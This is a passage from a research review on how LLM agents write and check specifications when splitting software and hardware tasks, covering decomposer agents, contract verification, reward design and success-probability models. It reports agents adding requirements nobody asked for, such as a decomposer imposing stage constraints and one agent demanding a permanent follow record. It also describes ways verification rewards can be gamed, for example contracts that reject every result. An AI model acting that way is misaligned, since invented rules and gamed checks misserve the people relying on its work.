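Red Planet Labs got the models to find the gradual design by requiring a calculation. The planning agent had to count seeks for clusters of 1, 16 and 128 partitions, weight them by how often each operation occurs, and redesign if the total grew substantially. The instructions didn't mention social networks. They replaced the vague aim that the system should scale with a number an agent could check. The count isn't enough by itself, because putting everything in one partition scores best on it but leaves the partitions unbalanced.

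### When the decomposer specifies too much

The models could separately solve the storage problem and the problem of delivering each new post to all of its author's followers. When they had to do both in one task, they went back to spreading every account over all the partitions. Red Planet Labs therefore added an agent that divided the task into stages, each with its own planning, coding and testing.

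At first, this decomposer wrote a self-contained specification for each stage, copying in the operations and the relevant workload figures. This worked badly because the decomposer often added constraints that the original specification didn't contain, for example about the boundaries between stages, and sometimes prescribed the design itself. The agents that built the stages then followed these choices.

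The company had seen the same thing earlier, within a single build. According to report #2 (June 2026), an agent that was supposed to list implied requirements sometimes also chose a data structure, and every later agent treated that choice as a requirement. Gaps in the original specification also led agents to add requirements. One agent decided that a timeline rebuilt after a failure must never show a post from before the user followed its author, which would have required the system to keep a permanent record of when each follow began. Nobody wanted this, so the agent's specification was too strong.

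The solution was to have the decomposer write only a scope for each stage instead of a specification. The scope names the operations the stage must provide and the purpose of the data it must store. It may not repeat or paraphrase any requirement or choose any mechanism, and the agents for every stage read the whole original specification. Each stage should contain one hard problem, and later stages build on the data that earlier ones created. With this change, the models consistently passed the combined task. They also passed a larger one, a chat system with rooms, threads and unread counts.

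The storage task took 60 to 90 minutes. The chat system, which the decomposer split into six or seven stages, took 4.5 to 8 hours. Red Planet Labs says the extra time is necessary because, in its experience, models can't fully solve such tasks without splitting them. The faster chat runs used Claude Fable for planning and Claude Opus for coding. When Opus did both, the runs took more than eight hours, much of it spent finding and correcting mistakes in the original design.

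This is a company's account of engineering work on its own product, with no controlled comparison. It gives no pass rates or numbers of runs, and the company kept revising its instructions. The switch to scopes also changed two things at once. It barred the decomposer from choosing designs and gave every agent the original text. A self-contained specification written under the same ban might have worked too.

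The stages are also much larger than functions, and they run one after another. Reading the full specification seven times is little work, but a thousand implementers who each had to read 10,000 words would read ten million words in total. The trial is better evidence about what to leave out of a specification than about how small the pieces can be.

### Code that only looks modular

Even if the decomposer sets sensible boundaries, implementers may not respect them. In *The Modular Imperative*, Kravchuk-Kirilyuk, Graciolli and Amin (2025) argue that language models imitate the appearance of modular code without following its principles. Putting code in separate files doesn't help if a change to one file still breaks another. They want developers to train and test models for modularity as well as for correct results.

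Their evidence comes from small experiments with Claude Sonnet 4. When they asked for a mock blog dashboard, the model wrote one file of 586 lines. When they also described the intended modules in Rubric, a language for specifying a program's structure, the model wrote separate files and about four times as much code, with no extra features. The components still depended on one another in hidden ways, and each had its own copy of the sample data, so a person would have had to keep the copies consistent.

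In another experiment, the model edited a to-do list program of about 100 lines in which each module had one job. When asked to check one field of a to-do item, the model should have changed one file, but in one of two runs it changed all four. When asked for a new module that counted items, the model wrote a clean one, but in one run the new module read another module's private data instead of calling the functions provided. Neither problem occurred with a Rubric specification.

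Kravchuk-Kirilyuk and colleagues conclude that models follow concrete rules, such as a ban on using another module's private names, better than broad aims such as "avoid tight coupling". That would explain why counting seeks worked when general advice had not. However, the experiments had only two runs each, the model dates from 2025, and Graciolli works at the company whose website hosts Rubric. Some design rules are also hard to make concrete. *ContextCov* (2026) cites a rule from the code editor VS Code that components must not directly use one another's stored data. A program can't enforce this rule just by checking which files import which, because whether code breaks the rule depends on what the code is for.

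### Modules that know nothing of each other

Daniel Jackson, a computer scientist at MIT, proposes structuring software so that most pieces need no shared design decisions. On Essence of Software, he gives the example of a blog where readers mark articles as favorites. Programmers usually organise such a program around objects such as users and articles, but favorites involve both, and in one code base the functions for favorites were split between the two.

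Jackson instead gives each purpose its own module, called a concept. A favorites concept owns the favorites data and knows nothing about any other concept. Short rules called synchronizations connect the concepts. In an example from Jackson (2025), in *the synergy of AI & modular design*, users need ten "karma" points before they can vote a post down. In a conventional program, the code for posts would call the code for users to check the points. In Jackson's version, the voting concept has never heard of karma, and a separate rule connects the two:

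```
when   a user asks to vote an item down
       and the user has at least 10 karma points
then   record the vote
```

This settles some design decisions for every piece at once. The general rule already covers who owns the favorites and who may change them, so no specification has to state it. A model can then write a concept without seeing the rest of the program.

In *What You See Is What It Does*, Meng and Jackson (2025) tried this on the server side of a blogging application. A model wrote each concept's specification from a short prompt and then wrote the code from the specification, seeing only that concept. Nearly all of these steps worked the first time. The model wrote the synchronizations from the concepts' specifications, without seeing their code, and these took several rounds. Tests revealed missing rules, but the standard tests didn't check that only a comment's author can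 delete it.

The rules can still contain bugs. In one case, when a new user chose an unacceptable password, the program rejected the password but kept the account it had just created. When the user tried again, the program reported that the name was taken. The user and password concepts each worked correctly, but the rules ran them in the wrong order. A model found the mistake when given the relevant rules. The fix changed one rule, added two, and left both concepts unchanged.

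So Jackson's structure moves the difficult agreements into a small part of the program, where they are easier to find, but somebody still has to specify them. Meng and Jackson acknowledge that they haven't systematically compared their program with conventional ones. They also found that splitting behavior into so many rules can make it harder to see everything that happens after a single request.

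### A proof that the wrong design is safe

In *Verified LLM-Driven Synthesis for Concept Design*, Cunha (2026) tested whether GPT-5.5 could write such rules from a formal requirement. When one application fails to process a message, it keeps the message in a "dead" queue to retry later. Operators often copy this queue to less protected storage, so no dead message may be labelled "sensitive".

GPT-5.5 proposed rules, and a checker looked for short sequences of actions that would violate the requirement. In nine runs over three applications, the model always found rules that passed, seven times on the first attempt. But all three runs for the message queue produced designs that nobody would want. Two met the requirement by removing the "sensitive" label. The third prevented anyone from labelling a dead message as sensitive, so the sensitive data stayed in the queue unmarked. For each of the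 other two applications, the three runs produced three different, plausible designs.

The requirement was correct but too weak to determine the design. Cunha therefore described the intended behavior of twelve designs twice, once as a prose instruction and once as a few sequences of actions marked as allowed or forbidden. One sequence allowed the program to retry a dead message after somebody labelled it sensitive. GPT-5.5 produced the intended design in all three runs for ten of the twelve designs when given the first set of sequences, and for eight when given the first prose instruction. After one round of revision, it did so for all twelve with sequences and eleven with prose.

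Like other examples, the sequences could lead the model to write rules that were too narrow. One design required retrying all the other dead messages before deleting a sensitive one. The sequences showed this with two dead messages, and the model wrote rules that worked only when there were exactly two. Adding a case with three fixed the problem.

GPT-5.5 could also propose the sequences itself, so the user only had to mark them as wanted or unwanted. With 20 proposals, it reliably produced nine of the twelve intended designs. It failed on one of the others because it never proposed a sequence in which an unregistered user joined a course. A decomposer could use such proposals to find out what its user wants before choosing a design, but only for the situations its proposals cover.

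### Splitting a chip into modules

Hardware is a useful second test because a chip module's specification has to include some design decisions. The modules need matching wires, and each must send its data in the clock cycle when the next one reads it. *Spec2RTL-Agent* (2025) reports that most systems at the time either generated small standalone modules or left engineers to split up the work.

In *LLM-based Hardware Development with Hierarchical IRs and End-to-End Multi-Agent Workflow*, Yin, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026) had models specify both design decisions and behaviour. One agent reads a description and a block diagram and writes a sketch of the modules and the wires between them. Another writes a specification for each module that gives its connections, the signals that start each operation, the timing of inputs and outputs, and what the module computes. For example, in a chip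 that classifies images, one module must load 32 numbers in two clock cycles, 16 at a time. Other agents build and test each module from its specification alone, then join the modules.

The researchers tried this on seven designs, which had 29 modules in total and included a simple processor. They checked the results with tests they had written by hand. With GPT-5.4, all seven designs and all 29 modules passed. Claude Opus 4.6 completed six designs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed five. To see which parts of the method mattered, Yin and colleagues removed them one at a time, using GPT-5.4 throughout.

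| Method | Designs that passed |
|---|---|
| Write the whole design repeatedly | 1 of 7 |
| Write it once and repair it repeatedly | 2 of 7 |
| Sketch of the modules, no specifications | 2 of 7 |
| Specification, but one undivided module | 5 of 7 |
| Sketch and specifications | 7 of 7 |

Splitting a design without specifying the pieces was no better than repairing a single program. A detailed specification helped a great deal even without splitting, and splitting then produced two more working designs. With only seven designs, the exact differences mean little, and removing the specifications may also have weakened the tests, because the system builds the tests from the specifications. Debugging also mattered, since the same specifications led to only four working designs with GPT-5 and a simpler repair method.

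This is much better than the results for software contracts, but the models had less to decide. The block diagram already showed the main parts, and the researchers had fixed a common way for modules to signal that data was ready. The designs were also modest, averaging about 780 lines of code. *ChipCraftBrain* (2026) describes a system in which a model writes the module specifications without a shared convention for these signals. The system builds the modules in order and shows each implementer the finished connections of earlier modules, so the implementers don't work from their specifications alone.

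Models seem better at keeping within a stated limit than at choosing a good design. In one task from *ArchEval v0.5* (2026), an agent had to design a rule for what a processor should drop from its cache, a small store of recently used data, within a strict memory budget. The agent's rule stayed within the budget but performed worse than the standard rule, which drops whatever has gone unused longest.

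### Turning chip specifications into assertions

Hardware engineers also write formal specifications called assertions, which describe how signals must behave over time. An assertion might require that every request get an answer within four clock cycles. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AssertLLM2*, asked six models to write assertions for 83 designs from their written specifications, without seeing the circuits. A verifier tried to prove each assertion on a correct version of the circuit. The researchers then applied the proven assertions to 20 versions of each design, each with one planted bug.

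| Model | Valid assertions per design | Proven | Bugs caught, one run | Bugs caught, three runs combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38 | 21 | 11.7% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30 | 22 | 10.2% | 14.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20 | 13 | 9.8% | 18.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 22 | 13 | 9.2% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Plus | 18 | 8 | 6.8% | 12.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13 | 5 | 5.1% | 8.0% |

The verifier sometimes ran out of time, so not all the unproven assertions were wrong. The low number of bugs caught is the more serious problem, because it means even the true assertions were usually too weak. Claude's assertions involved signals connected to 66% of the circuit on average, but the proofs depended on only 23% of it. For example, an assertion that at most one of several signals is on at a time may involve a lot of circuitry without restricting what most of it does.

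*LLM Assisted Verification Assertion Generation* (2026), a review of such work, lists other common faults. Models use signal names that don't exist in the circuit, repeat themselves, and write assertions that are vacuously true. For instance, "every request gets an answer" is true if no request can ever occur. Wrong names are partly due to the task, because a written specification may not name every signal. A decomposer that chooses the names would avoid that problem, but it would still have to write assertions strong enough to exclude faulty circuits.

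## Can a wrong specification be caught before or after the pieces are built?

A verifier can check that code meets a specification, but it can't check that the specification matches what somebody intended. Every method of catching a wrong specification therefore compares it with a substitute for that intention, such as sample results, the code that calls the function, or a user's answers to questions. Models are unreliable at checking specifications they wrote themselves. In Verus-SpecGym, GPT-5.3-Codex approved about a quarter of its own wrong specifications.

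A mistake in a contract is easier to fix before the implementers start, because the decomposer only has to correct the contract. After that, somebody may also have to rebuild the function and everything that relies on it.

### Testing a contract with right and wrong results

The most direct test of a contract is to try it on right and wrong results, as the benchmarks do. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to 14,936 specifications of Java functions, written by six language models and two older tools. OpenJML, a verifier for Java, had accepted them all. Yet 22.7% had no postcondition, so OpenJML had no claim about the result to check, and 5.6% came with a program that the model had changed.

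Other specifications had subtler faults. One function swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. The model's postcondition requires only that a lowercase letter become some capital letter, so a function that turned b into Q would satisfy it. The postcondition puts no condition on the result for other inputs. The precondition excludes characters such as "+", which the function handles correctly. The contract needs a tighter postcondition and a looser precondition, but OpenJML reports no error in either.

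To find such faults, Spec-Harness runs a trusted version of the function, collects correct results, and then alters them, for example by adding 1 to a number. It also collects inputs that make the function fail, which a good precondition should exclude. For each case, the verifier tries to prove that the contract accepts it and, separately, that the contract rejects it. If neither proof succeeds, the case doesn't count. Separate scores show whether the precondition or the postcondition is at fault, and whether it is too weak or too strong.

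Misu and colleagues counted a postcondition as adequate if it accepted at least 75% of the correct results and rejected at least 75% of the altered ones. Only 35.6% of the verified specifications met this standard. Houdini, a tool that predates language models, had the best verification rate but almost no adequate specifications. It starts with a large set of possible clauses and removes those that the verifier disproves. The verifier never disproves a precondition, so contradictory ones remain. Together they can rule out every input, and any code satisfies a contract that permits no inputs. Among Houdini's specifications that had a postcondition, 90.7% excluded every valid input in the tests.

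The scores can also guide a model while it writes a specification. Misu and colleagues gave three coding agents up to ten tool calls per function, with or without access to the scores. The table shows the results for 120 functions from FormalBench, measured with test cases that the agents had not seen. A specification had to pass verification to count as adequate.

| Agent | Adequate, without scores | Adequate, with scores | Verified, without scores | Verified, with scores |
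|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-6.1-Sol) | 25% | 41% | 74% | 69% |
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 23% | 28% | 68% | 45% |
| VeriAct (GPT-6.1-Sol) | 25% | 28% | 87% | 68% |

Of the gains in the table, only Codex's is too large to be chance. On another 120 functions, Codex rose from 60% to 75% and Claude Code from 52% to 62%. Fewer specifications passed verification because a tighter contract is harder to prove. Claude Code submitted 37 specifications that reached the target scores but failed verification.

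A good score is only rough evidence that a specification is correct. Two doctoral students rated 100 of the specifications and agreed with the tool on 67. Most disagreements involved preconditions that excluded valid inputs. The tool scores preconditions separately from postconditions.

The bigger problem is that Spec-Harness gets its right results from a working program, which a decomposer doesn't yet have.

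### Strict is not the same as faithful

Once an implementer has finished, there is a program to run, but its results may be wrong. SpecRL, the small model that Huang and colleagues trained, shows why this matters. Its training reward has four parts, each of which counts only if the earlier ones succeeded:

```
reward  =  0.05  if the answer contains readable code
        +  0.15  if the code compiles
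        +  0.30  if the program verifies against the contract
        +  0.50  × the share of wrong results that the contract rejects
```

A language model proposes inputs, the system runs the program on them, and the model suggests plausible changes to the outputs to produce the wrong results. Suppose the earlier function for finding the largest number in a list returns -1 for an empty list. For the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, the wrong results might be 14 (the sum), 100 and 3, and for the empty list, 99. A contract that covers only non-empty lists and requires a result no smaller than any element rejects only the 3, so it gets a reward of 0.625. If the contract also requires the result to be in the list, it rejects 14 and 100 too, and the reward rises to 0.875. Also requiring -1 for the empty list brings the reward to 1.

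SpecRL's reward rises with each wrong result a specification rejects, so the model is rewarded for adding missing clauses. A reward for matching a reference contract stops rising once the specification matches the reference, which may be weak. In one case, the function looked for an item by name. The reference required a matching item to exist whenever the function returned "found", but it allowed "not found" even when the item was there, and it rejected only two of eight wrong results. A model trained to match references wrote a specification that ruled out "not found" when the item came first in the list, and it rejected five. SpecRL's specification ruled it out for every position and rejected all eight.

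The verification step is essential because a contract can reject every wrong result by simply rejecting all results. When Huang and colleagues removed that step from the reward for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, its contracts rejected 29% of the wrong results instead of 22%, but passed verification less often than before the reinforcement learning.

The reward measures how well a contract matches the program's actual behavior, bugs included. Suppose an implementer's search for the leftmost 20 in 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 returns index 2 instead of 1. The system would record 2 as the right result and might use 1 as an example of a wrong one. The model would then earn more for a contract that rejects the intended answer.

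Strictness can do harm even when the code is correct. Suppose callers need any position that holds 20, and positions 1, 2 and 3 all do. A contract that accepts any of the three is faithful to that need, but the program returns only one of them, so a contract that forbids the other two earns a higher reward. Every future implementer would then have to return the same position as the first program. This would break Parnas's rule that a specification should contain no more than other people need. A measure of strictness is therefore useful for describing finished code, but a decomposer that optimized for it would write contracts that are too strict.

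### Testing a specification before any code exists

*Expecto* (Lee and Heo, 2026) describes a system that needs only a prose description and, optionally, a few examples of correct results. A language model writes the specification from the top down. It states the main condition in formal logic and describes any helper conditions in prose, then formalizes the helpers one at a time. After each step, a program called a solver checks whether the unfinished specification could still accept the examples.

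In one contest problem, a bomb destroys all the walls in one row and one column of a grid, and the program must find a position for the bomb that clears every wall. One example places the bomb at row 1, column 1 of a single-cell grid, so positions count from 1. Suppose the main condition requires a valid position that clears all the walls, but the model defines "valid" by counting from 0, which puts row 1, column 1 outside the grid. The solver finds that the example fails under any definition of "clears all the walls", so Expecto returns the error to the model before the model writes the rest of the specification.

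Using GPT-4.1-mini and three examples per problem, Expecto wrote acceptable specifications for 103 of 164 HumanEval+ problems and 59 of 127 harder APPS problems. Writing the whole specification at once, with the same checks, succeeded on 75 and 26. Part of the gain came from trying several versions of each step, which raised model calls from about 4 to 19 per HumanEval+ problem and from about 6 to 27 per APPS problem. Removing the three examples lowered Expecto's totals to 93 and 40.

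A specification counted as "acceptable" if it accepted every right result and rejected more than half of the wrong ones, which is a lenient standard. Even so, most of the failed specifications were too weak, accepting every right result but too many wrong ones (42 of 61 on HumanEval+ and 51 of 68 on APPS). This follows from the method, which starts with a specification that accepts everything and adds conditions. The examples show only right results, so they can reveal a condition that is too strong but not one that is missing.

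The same weakness appeared on 501 Java methods linked to known bugs. Expecto's specifications accepted the correct behavior and caught the bug for 42 methods. For another 401, they accepted the correct behavior but missed the bug. A decomposer could reduce the number of missed bugs by adding examples of results the function must not return, though it would need to predict the likely mistakes.

### Working down from the whole program

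Samples of right and wrong results treat each function by itself. A decomposer has another source of evidence, because it knows what the finished program is for and which function calls which. If the whole program has a formal specification, a verifier can use the following argument:

```
the contracts of the pieces together imply the contract of the whole
the code of each piece satisfies the contract of that piece
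------------------------------------------------------------------
the whole program satisfies the contract of the whole
```

For the argument to hold, each internal contract has to be strong enough for its callers to rely on and weak enough for its code to satisfy. Only the whole program's contract has to match what people intend, so they would have one specification to review instead of hundreds.

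*CONVER* (Pirzada, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to C programs that end with an assertion, a condition that must hold at that point. A language model proposes a contract for each function, and the tool ESBMC checks the two premises separately. Suppose a shop's program calls a function `discount` and asserts that no customer pays less than zero. The model first proposes a contract that requires only that the discounted price be no higher than the original.

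ESBMC replaces the call with this contract and checks whether the assertion can fail. The contract permits a price of -5, which ESBMC reports as a counterexample. The model then strengthens the contract to require a price of at least 0, and ESBMC checks the code of `discount` against the stronger contract. If the code always subtracts 5, a price of 3 becomes -2 and the check fails. The model normally responds to this kind of failure by relaxing the contract, but then the assertion fails again. No contract can pass both checks, because the program is wrong.

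ConVer allows five rounds of such corrections, then up to five more in which the model also sees the counterexamples collected so far. The table shows how many programs passed both checks.

| Programs | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3.5-Plus | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 simple programs, mostly under 100 lines | 96% | 89% | 82% |
| 6 programs that read security certificates | 33% | 50% | 50% |
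| 11 programs with difficult loops or recursion | 55% | 55% | 64% |
| 24 generated programs of 2,000 to 4,300 lines | 62% | 46% | 50% |

On the simple programs, more than nine in ten successes needed only one round, so the models' contracts were usually good enough from the start. Scores on DafnyComp were far lower, in the single digits, but its tasks are harder. Each simple program has one assertion, which is all the contracts have to support. ConVer's contracts also can't express conditions on every element of a list, such as the requirement that `sort` in the median program keep every number.

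Without contracts, ESBMC verified 42% of the 24 large programs. Contracts from the best model raised this to 62%, mainly because they let ESBMC check a large program in parts. Pirzada and colleagues ran each set-up once, so differences of a program or two between models mean little.

ConVer starts with finished code, but it checks the assertion using only the main program and the contracts. A decomposer could run the same check before anyone builds the functions and find every contract that is too weak for its callers. The check would not find contracts that no code can satisfy, which become apparent only when an implementer fails.

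The method also can't detect a weak assertion. If `discount` always returned 0, every item would be free, yet the program would satisfy both the contract and the assertion. Checks below the level of the assertion won't expose the mistake unless somebody adds the requirement that the shop must charge the advertised price.

### Proving the caller and testing the rest

Proving every piece is often impractical, especially when a small program relies on a large library. *Verification Modulo Tested Library Contracts* (Uppar, Muhammad and colleagues, 2026) proves only the calling program, assuming the library's contracts hold, and tests the library against those contracts. If a test shows the library breaking a contract, the system gives that case to the model, which must write a contract that allows it and still lets the caller be proved.

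The experiment used 43 C++ programs whose libraries had between 100 and 3,000 lines, many of them adapted from code that Facebook and Google use. The testing tool had up to 500 seconds in each round to find a violation. Gemini 2.5 Pro found contracts that passed for 38 programs. A conventional learning algorithm found them for 19, often failing because its fixed set of formulas could not express the necessary condition.

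The number rose to 41 when each contract had to hold only for the calls that the program makes. For example, a program might put non-negative numbers into a set, remove them one by one and add them up. To prove that the total is not negative, it is enough to assume that every removed number is non-negative. That assumption is false for sets in general but true for this program's set, and it is much simpler than a contract that tracks everything in the set.

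Such contracts are easier to write, but more false ones pass the tests. Uppar and colleagues describe a program that adds a negative number to the set only if a counter equals 1,729. The tests will probably never trigger that insertion, so the false contract passes and the system "proves" an incorrect program correct. If the contract had to hold for every possible caller, a test could insert a negative number and show that it is false.

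A contract tied to one caller would also be a bad specification to build from. An implementer who saw only "removing an item gives a non-negative number" might drop or alter negative numbers to comply. The contract has to state the condition on what goes into the set so that someone can build the function without seeing the program around it.

### Lemmas as specifications

Mathematicians split work in a similar way when they prove a theorem through lemmas, smaller statements that together imply it. In a proof language such as Lean, a lemma exactly specifies a piece of work, and the implementer's job is to prove it. Lean can check that the lemmas imply the theorem while the lemmas' own proofs are still blank, so it checks that the pieces fit together before anyone has built them.

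*Goedel-Architect* (Chung, Cai and colleagues, 2026) can catch wrong specifications while the pieces are being built, in a setting very close to fine-grained decomposition. A model writes a plan of definitions and lemmas, and separate provers work on the lemmas in parallel. Each prover sees only its own lemma and the earlier results that the plan allows it to use. If it fails, it reports whether the lemma seems false or merely too hard. It can also prove the lemma's negation, which shows that the specification was wrong. The model then corrects false lemmas, splits hard ones and keeps those already proved.

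With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the first plan was enough to solve 200 of 672 university competition problems. After up to 16 revisions, the total reached 508, and the whole run cost $294. Most first plans therefore contained something the provers could not prove, but these totals don't show how often a lemma was false and how often it was just hard to prove. Some of the later successes may have come from extra attempts rather than better plans.

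The check that the lemmas imply the theorem has a loophole, because a false statement implies anything. A model could propose the lemma that an empty list has a positive length, derive the theorem from it, and leave a prover with an impossible job. In software, a contract that no code can satisfy has the same effect. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Goedel-Code-Prover*, guard against this by trying each lemma on random inputs and discarding the whole split if any lemma fails. Their system proves that existing programs meet their specifications, and it gives each split the score

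```
score  =  v × max(0, 1 - d(lemmas) / d(goal))
```

Here v is 1 if the lemmas imply the goal and pass the random tests, and 0 otherwise. The function d counts the operations in a statement. For several lemmas, its value is slightly above that of the largest lemma. If a goal with 18 operations splits into lemmas with 7 and 8, the score is slightly below 1 - 8/18 ≈ 0.56.

Li and colleagues trained a small model on this score. It proved 62.0% of 427 program-verification tasks, 2.6 times as many as the best other model they tested, though the other models did not have the same computing budget. Random tests can still miss a lemma that is false only in rare cases.

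The score also gives no credit for a split that leaves one lemma as hard as the original goal. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) uses grading rules for the same purpose, rejecting a plan if a lemma is false or merely restates the theorem. The rules also require each lemma to define everything it refers to, since a prover will work on it alone. These rules would suit function specifications too. For example, they would reject the kind of split made by the DecompRL decomposers that drifted towards putting everything into one function.

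Mathematics has a large advantage over software here because the theorem is known and exact before the work begins. The specification of a new program usually starts as a few paragraphs of prose, and checks on the lemmas or contracts can't make up for a mistake in translating that prose into a formal specification.

### Asking the user

A person's judgement matters most in specifying the whole program, but few users can read formal logic. Lahiri proposes asking them about examples instead. The system TiCoder has a model write several versions of the code and looks for inputs that give different results across versions. It then shows the user one such input with a possible result and asks whether the result is right.

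For a request to find the elements that two lists share, TiCoder might ask the user whether the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2. If the user says no, TiCoder discards every version of the code that keeps repeats. In one study, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with TiCoder and 40% without it. The study was small and used benchmark problems. The method also can't reveal a misunderstanding that all the versions share, because their outputs would not differ.

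This would be hard to extend to every function in a large program. With 300 internal functions and three questions for each, a user who took 20 seconds per question would spend five hours answering. Many of the answers would be worthless, because the user never asked for these functions and has no view on whether a search should return -1 or the length of the list when it finds nothing. The right answer depends on how the callers use the result, so a top-down check can supply it without involving the user.

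Some questions about internal functions matter to the user only because they affect the finished program. Few people could say whether the contract for `sort` should require it to keep repeated numbers, but most could say whether the median of 9, 1, 1, 5, 1 should be 1 or 5, which settles the same point. A decomposer could therefore look for inputs where two readings of an internal contract give the user different results, and ask only about those. TiCoder finds such inputs by writing and running many versions of the code, and Lahiri warns that this takes a lot of computation when a task involves several functions.

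People can also review rules that cover many functions at once. A class invariant is a condition on stored data that every function in a class must preserve, and Lahiri argues that one well-chosen invariant can replace hundreds of separate specifications. In the class that keeps student records, an invariant might require every score to belong to an enrolled student. A teacher could confirm that rule without knowing which functions the program contains, and a verifier could then check each function against it.

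## When does splitting a task still pay?

No check catches every wrong specification, so a program built from many pieces has to cope with the ones that slip through. A simple model shows how few it can afford. A decomposer splits a program into n functions and gets each specification right with probability q. Given a right specification, an implementer builds the function correctly with probability p. If one bad function is enough to break the program, and mistakes are independent of one another, then

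```
P(the whole program works)  =  (p × q)^n
```

Suppose the implementers never make a mistake, so p is 1. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model in Verus-SpecGym, specified 77.8% of the problems correctly. At that rate, a program with five functions would work only 29% of the time. A decomposer that got 99% of its specifications right would succeed 95% of the time with five functions, but only 37% of the time with 100. For a 95% chance of success with 100 functions, q has to be about 0.9995, which allows roughly one wrong specification in 2,000.

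| Specifications right | 5 functions | 20 functions | 100 functions | 1,000 functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77.8% | 29% | 0.7% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.95% | 99.8% | 99% | 95% | 61% |

Voting, as used in MAKER, raises p but not q, because every implementer of a function reads the same specification. A program of 100 functions with p = 0.95 and q = 0.99 has a 0.2% chance of working without voting. Under MAKER's assumptions, requiring a lead of three votes raises p to about 0.9999 and the program's chance of working to 36%. More votes can't raise that chance above 37%, the limit set by the specifications.

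### Why the real odds differ

Mistakes in specifications are unlikely to be independent, because a decomposer may be better at some kinds of program than others. Suppose it gets every specification right on half of its projects and has a 98% chance of getting each one right on the other half. Its average is still 99%, but its chance of writing 100 right specifications for a project rises to 57%, because it always succeeds on the first half and succeeds 13% of the time on the second. For a given average, variation between projects always makes complete success more likely than the formula predicts.

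The formula can also overestimate the benefit of splitting, because q may fall when functions have to fit together. In CodeWalk, GPT-5.6-Sol completed far fewer chains of three functions than expected from its score on single functions. Those tasks included proofs, so the size of the drop may differ for contracts alone, but it is still risky to use a success rate measured on isolated functions as q.

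Some wrong specifications do no harm, like the swapped comments in Parsel's Game of Life program. Tests of the whole program also expose some of the harmful mistakes in time for somebody to correct them. If a share h of wrong specifications would break the program, and testing leads to the repair of a share c of those, then with perfect implementers

```
P(the whole program works)  =  (1 - (1-q) × h × (1-c))^n
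```

With q = 0.99, h = 0.5 and c = 0.9, a program of 100 functions works 95% of the time instead of 37%. So with good enough tests, a decomposer that gets one specification in 100 wrong could match one that gets one in 2,000 wrong. With q = 0.778 and the same h and c, the program works only 33% of the time. These values of h and c are illustrative, and raising c takes a lot of work, because a failed test of the whole program shows that something is wrong but not which of the 100 contracts is wrong.

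### The cost of precision

A decomposer can try to raise q by writing fuller specifications, but at some point this becomes as much work as writing the code. Livshits (2026), in Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum*, calls this problem "specification inversion". Proving a program correct requires a complete formal specification of what it should do. For a messy real application, Livshits argues, that specification is often longer than the application and harder to write. The difficulty of saying exactly what the program should do only moves from the code to the specification. Livshits expects each line of a specification to take more thought than a line of code, because programmers normally work out a specification in their heads while they write the code.

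Livshits writes about full proofs of whole applications and gives no measurements. But the same problem is more likely with small pieces, because the length of a contract depends on what callers need to know about a function rather than on how much code it contains. In the program that computes a median, the contract for `sort` has two clauses whether its code takes five lines or 500. The contract for `middle` is longer than its one line of code.

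Suppose a program has 10,000 lines and the average contract takes ten. If the program is split into 1,000-line pieces, it needs ten contracts, or 100 lines of specification. With ten-line pieces, it needs 1,000 contracts, which together are as long as the program, so the decomposer has done much of the thinking that splitting was supposed to spread among the implementers. Small pieces are more worthwhile when a short contract covers a lot of work, as with a sorting function or the fast test for prime numbers in Ought's relay.

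A stricter form of specification can also be incomplete. Livshits recommends property-based testing, where a tool generates thousands of random inputs and checks that every result obeys a general rule. The example rule, for a sorting function, requires only that no number in the result be larger than the next. A function that always returned an empty list would pass, which is the same gap that broke the median program.

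### Asking for less code at a time

Small pieces worked better in some experiments. Yellin (2025), in *LLM Agents for Generating Microservice-based Applications*, tested OpenAI's o3-mini on microservices, small programs that each handle one part of an application and answer requests over a network. One application was for a restaurant. Its "dishes" service let the owner add, change and delete dishes and let customers look them up, and its "ratings" service recorded customers' ratings of the dishes.

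The model first wrote each service as a whole. It then wrote the code for one type of request at a time, such as adding a dish, and a program inserted that code into a correct version of the rest of the service. In both setups, the model had one chance to repair code that failed.

| Share of tests passed | Whole service, first try | Whole service, after repair | One request type, first try | One request type, after repair |
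|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dishes | 23.6% | 25.8% | 48.5% | 77.8% |
| Ratings | 10.8% | 39.2% | 33.3% | 63.2% |

The averages for single requests weight each type of request equally, although some types had seven tests and others only one. Counting every test of the dishes service equally gives about 50% on the first try and 70% after repair, which is still far better than the result for the whole service.

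Much of the improvement probably comes from the correct code around each piece. When the model wrote only the code for adding a dish, it passed 23.8% of the tests on the first try, about the same as when it wrote the whole service. It passed 78.5% when it wrote only the code for looking up dishes, and 91.7% when it wrote only the code for deleting them. In the whole service, a fault in adding dishes makes the later tests fail too, because there is no dish to look up or delete. That fault would spread the same way in a program made entirely of generated pieces.

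Yellin also notes that the prompts for single requests contained extra help: the name of the database collection, the code for checking a user's identity and the available software packages. A decomposer would have to make and write down these shared decisions. Yellin also wrote the specification, then wrote and tested a full implementation, correcting the specification whenever a failure exposed a mistake or an ambiguity. So the experiment supports the claim that implementers do better with small pieces when q is close to 1 and the neighboring code works, but it does not show whether a model could create those conditions.

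Repair worked much better on the code for a single request than on the whole service, which may be the more useful finding. One recurring bug left a database identifier in the answer to a request, which crashed the program. The model never fixed this bug when repairing the whole service, but it did in 10 of 12 attempts when repairing only the code for adding a dish. With less code to examine, the model could make better use of the error message.

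### Writing the specification first

A system can also gain from writing a specification without splitting the code. *SpecFirst* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tests this on ProgramBench, a benchmark of 200 command-line programs, including the database SQLite. A model has to rebuild each program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. One agent only investigates the program. It tries unusual inputs, provokes errors, combines options, and writes its findings under six headings such as "Error patterns" and "Edge cases". A second agent then writes the code, and can still run the original program when the specification is unclear.

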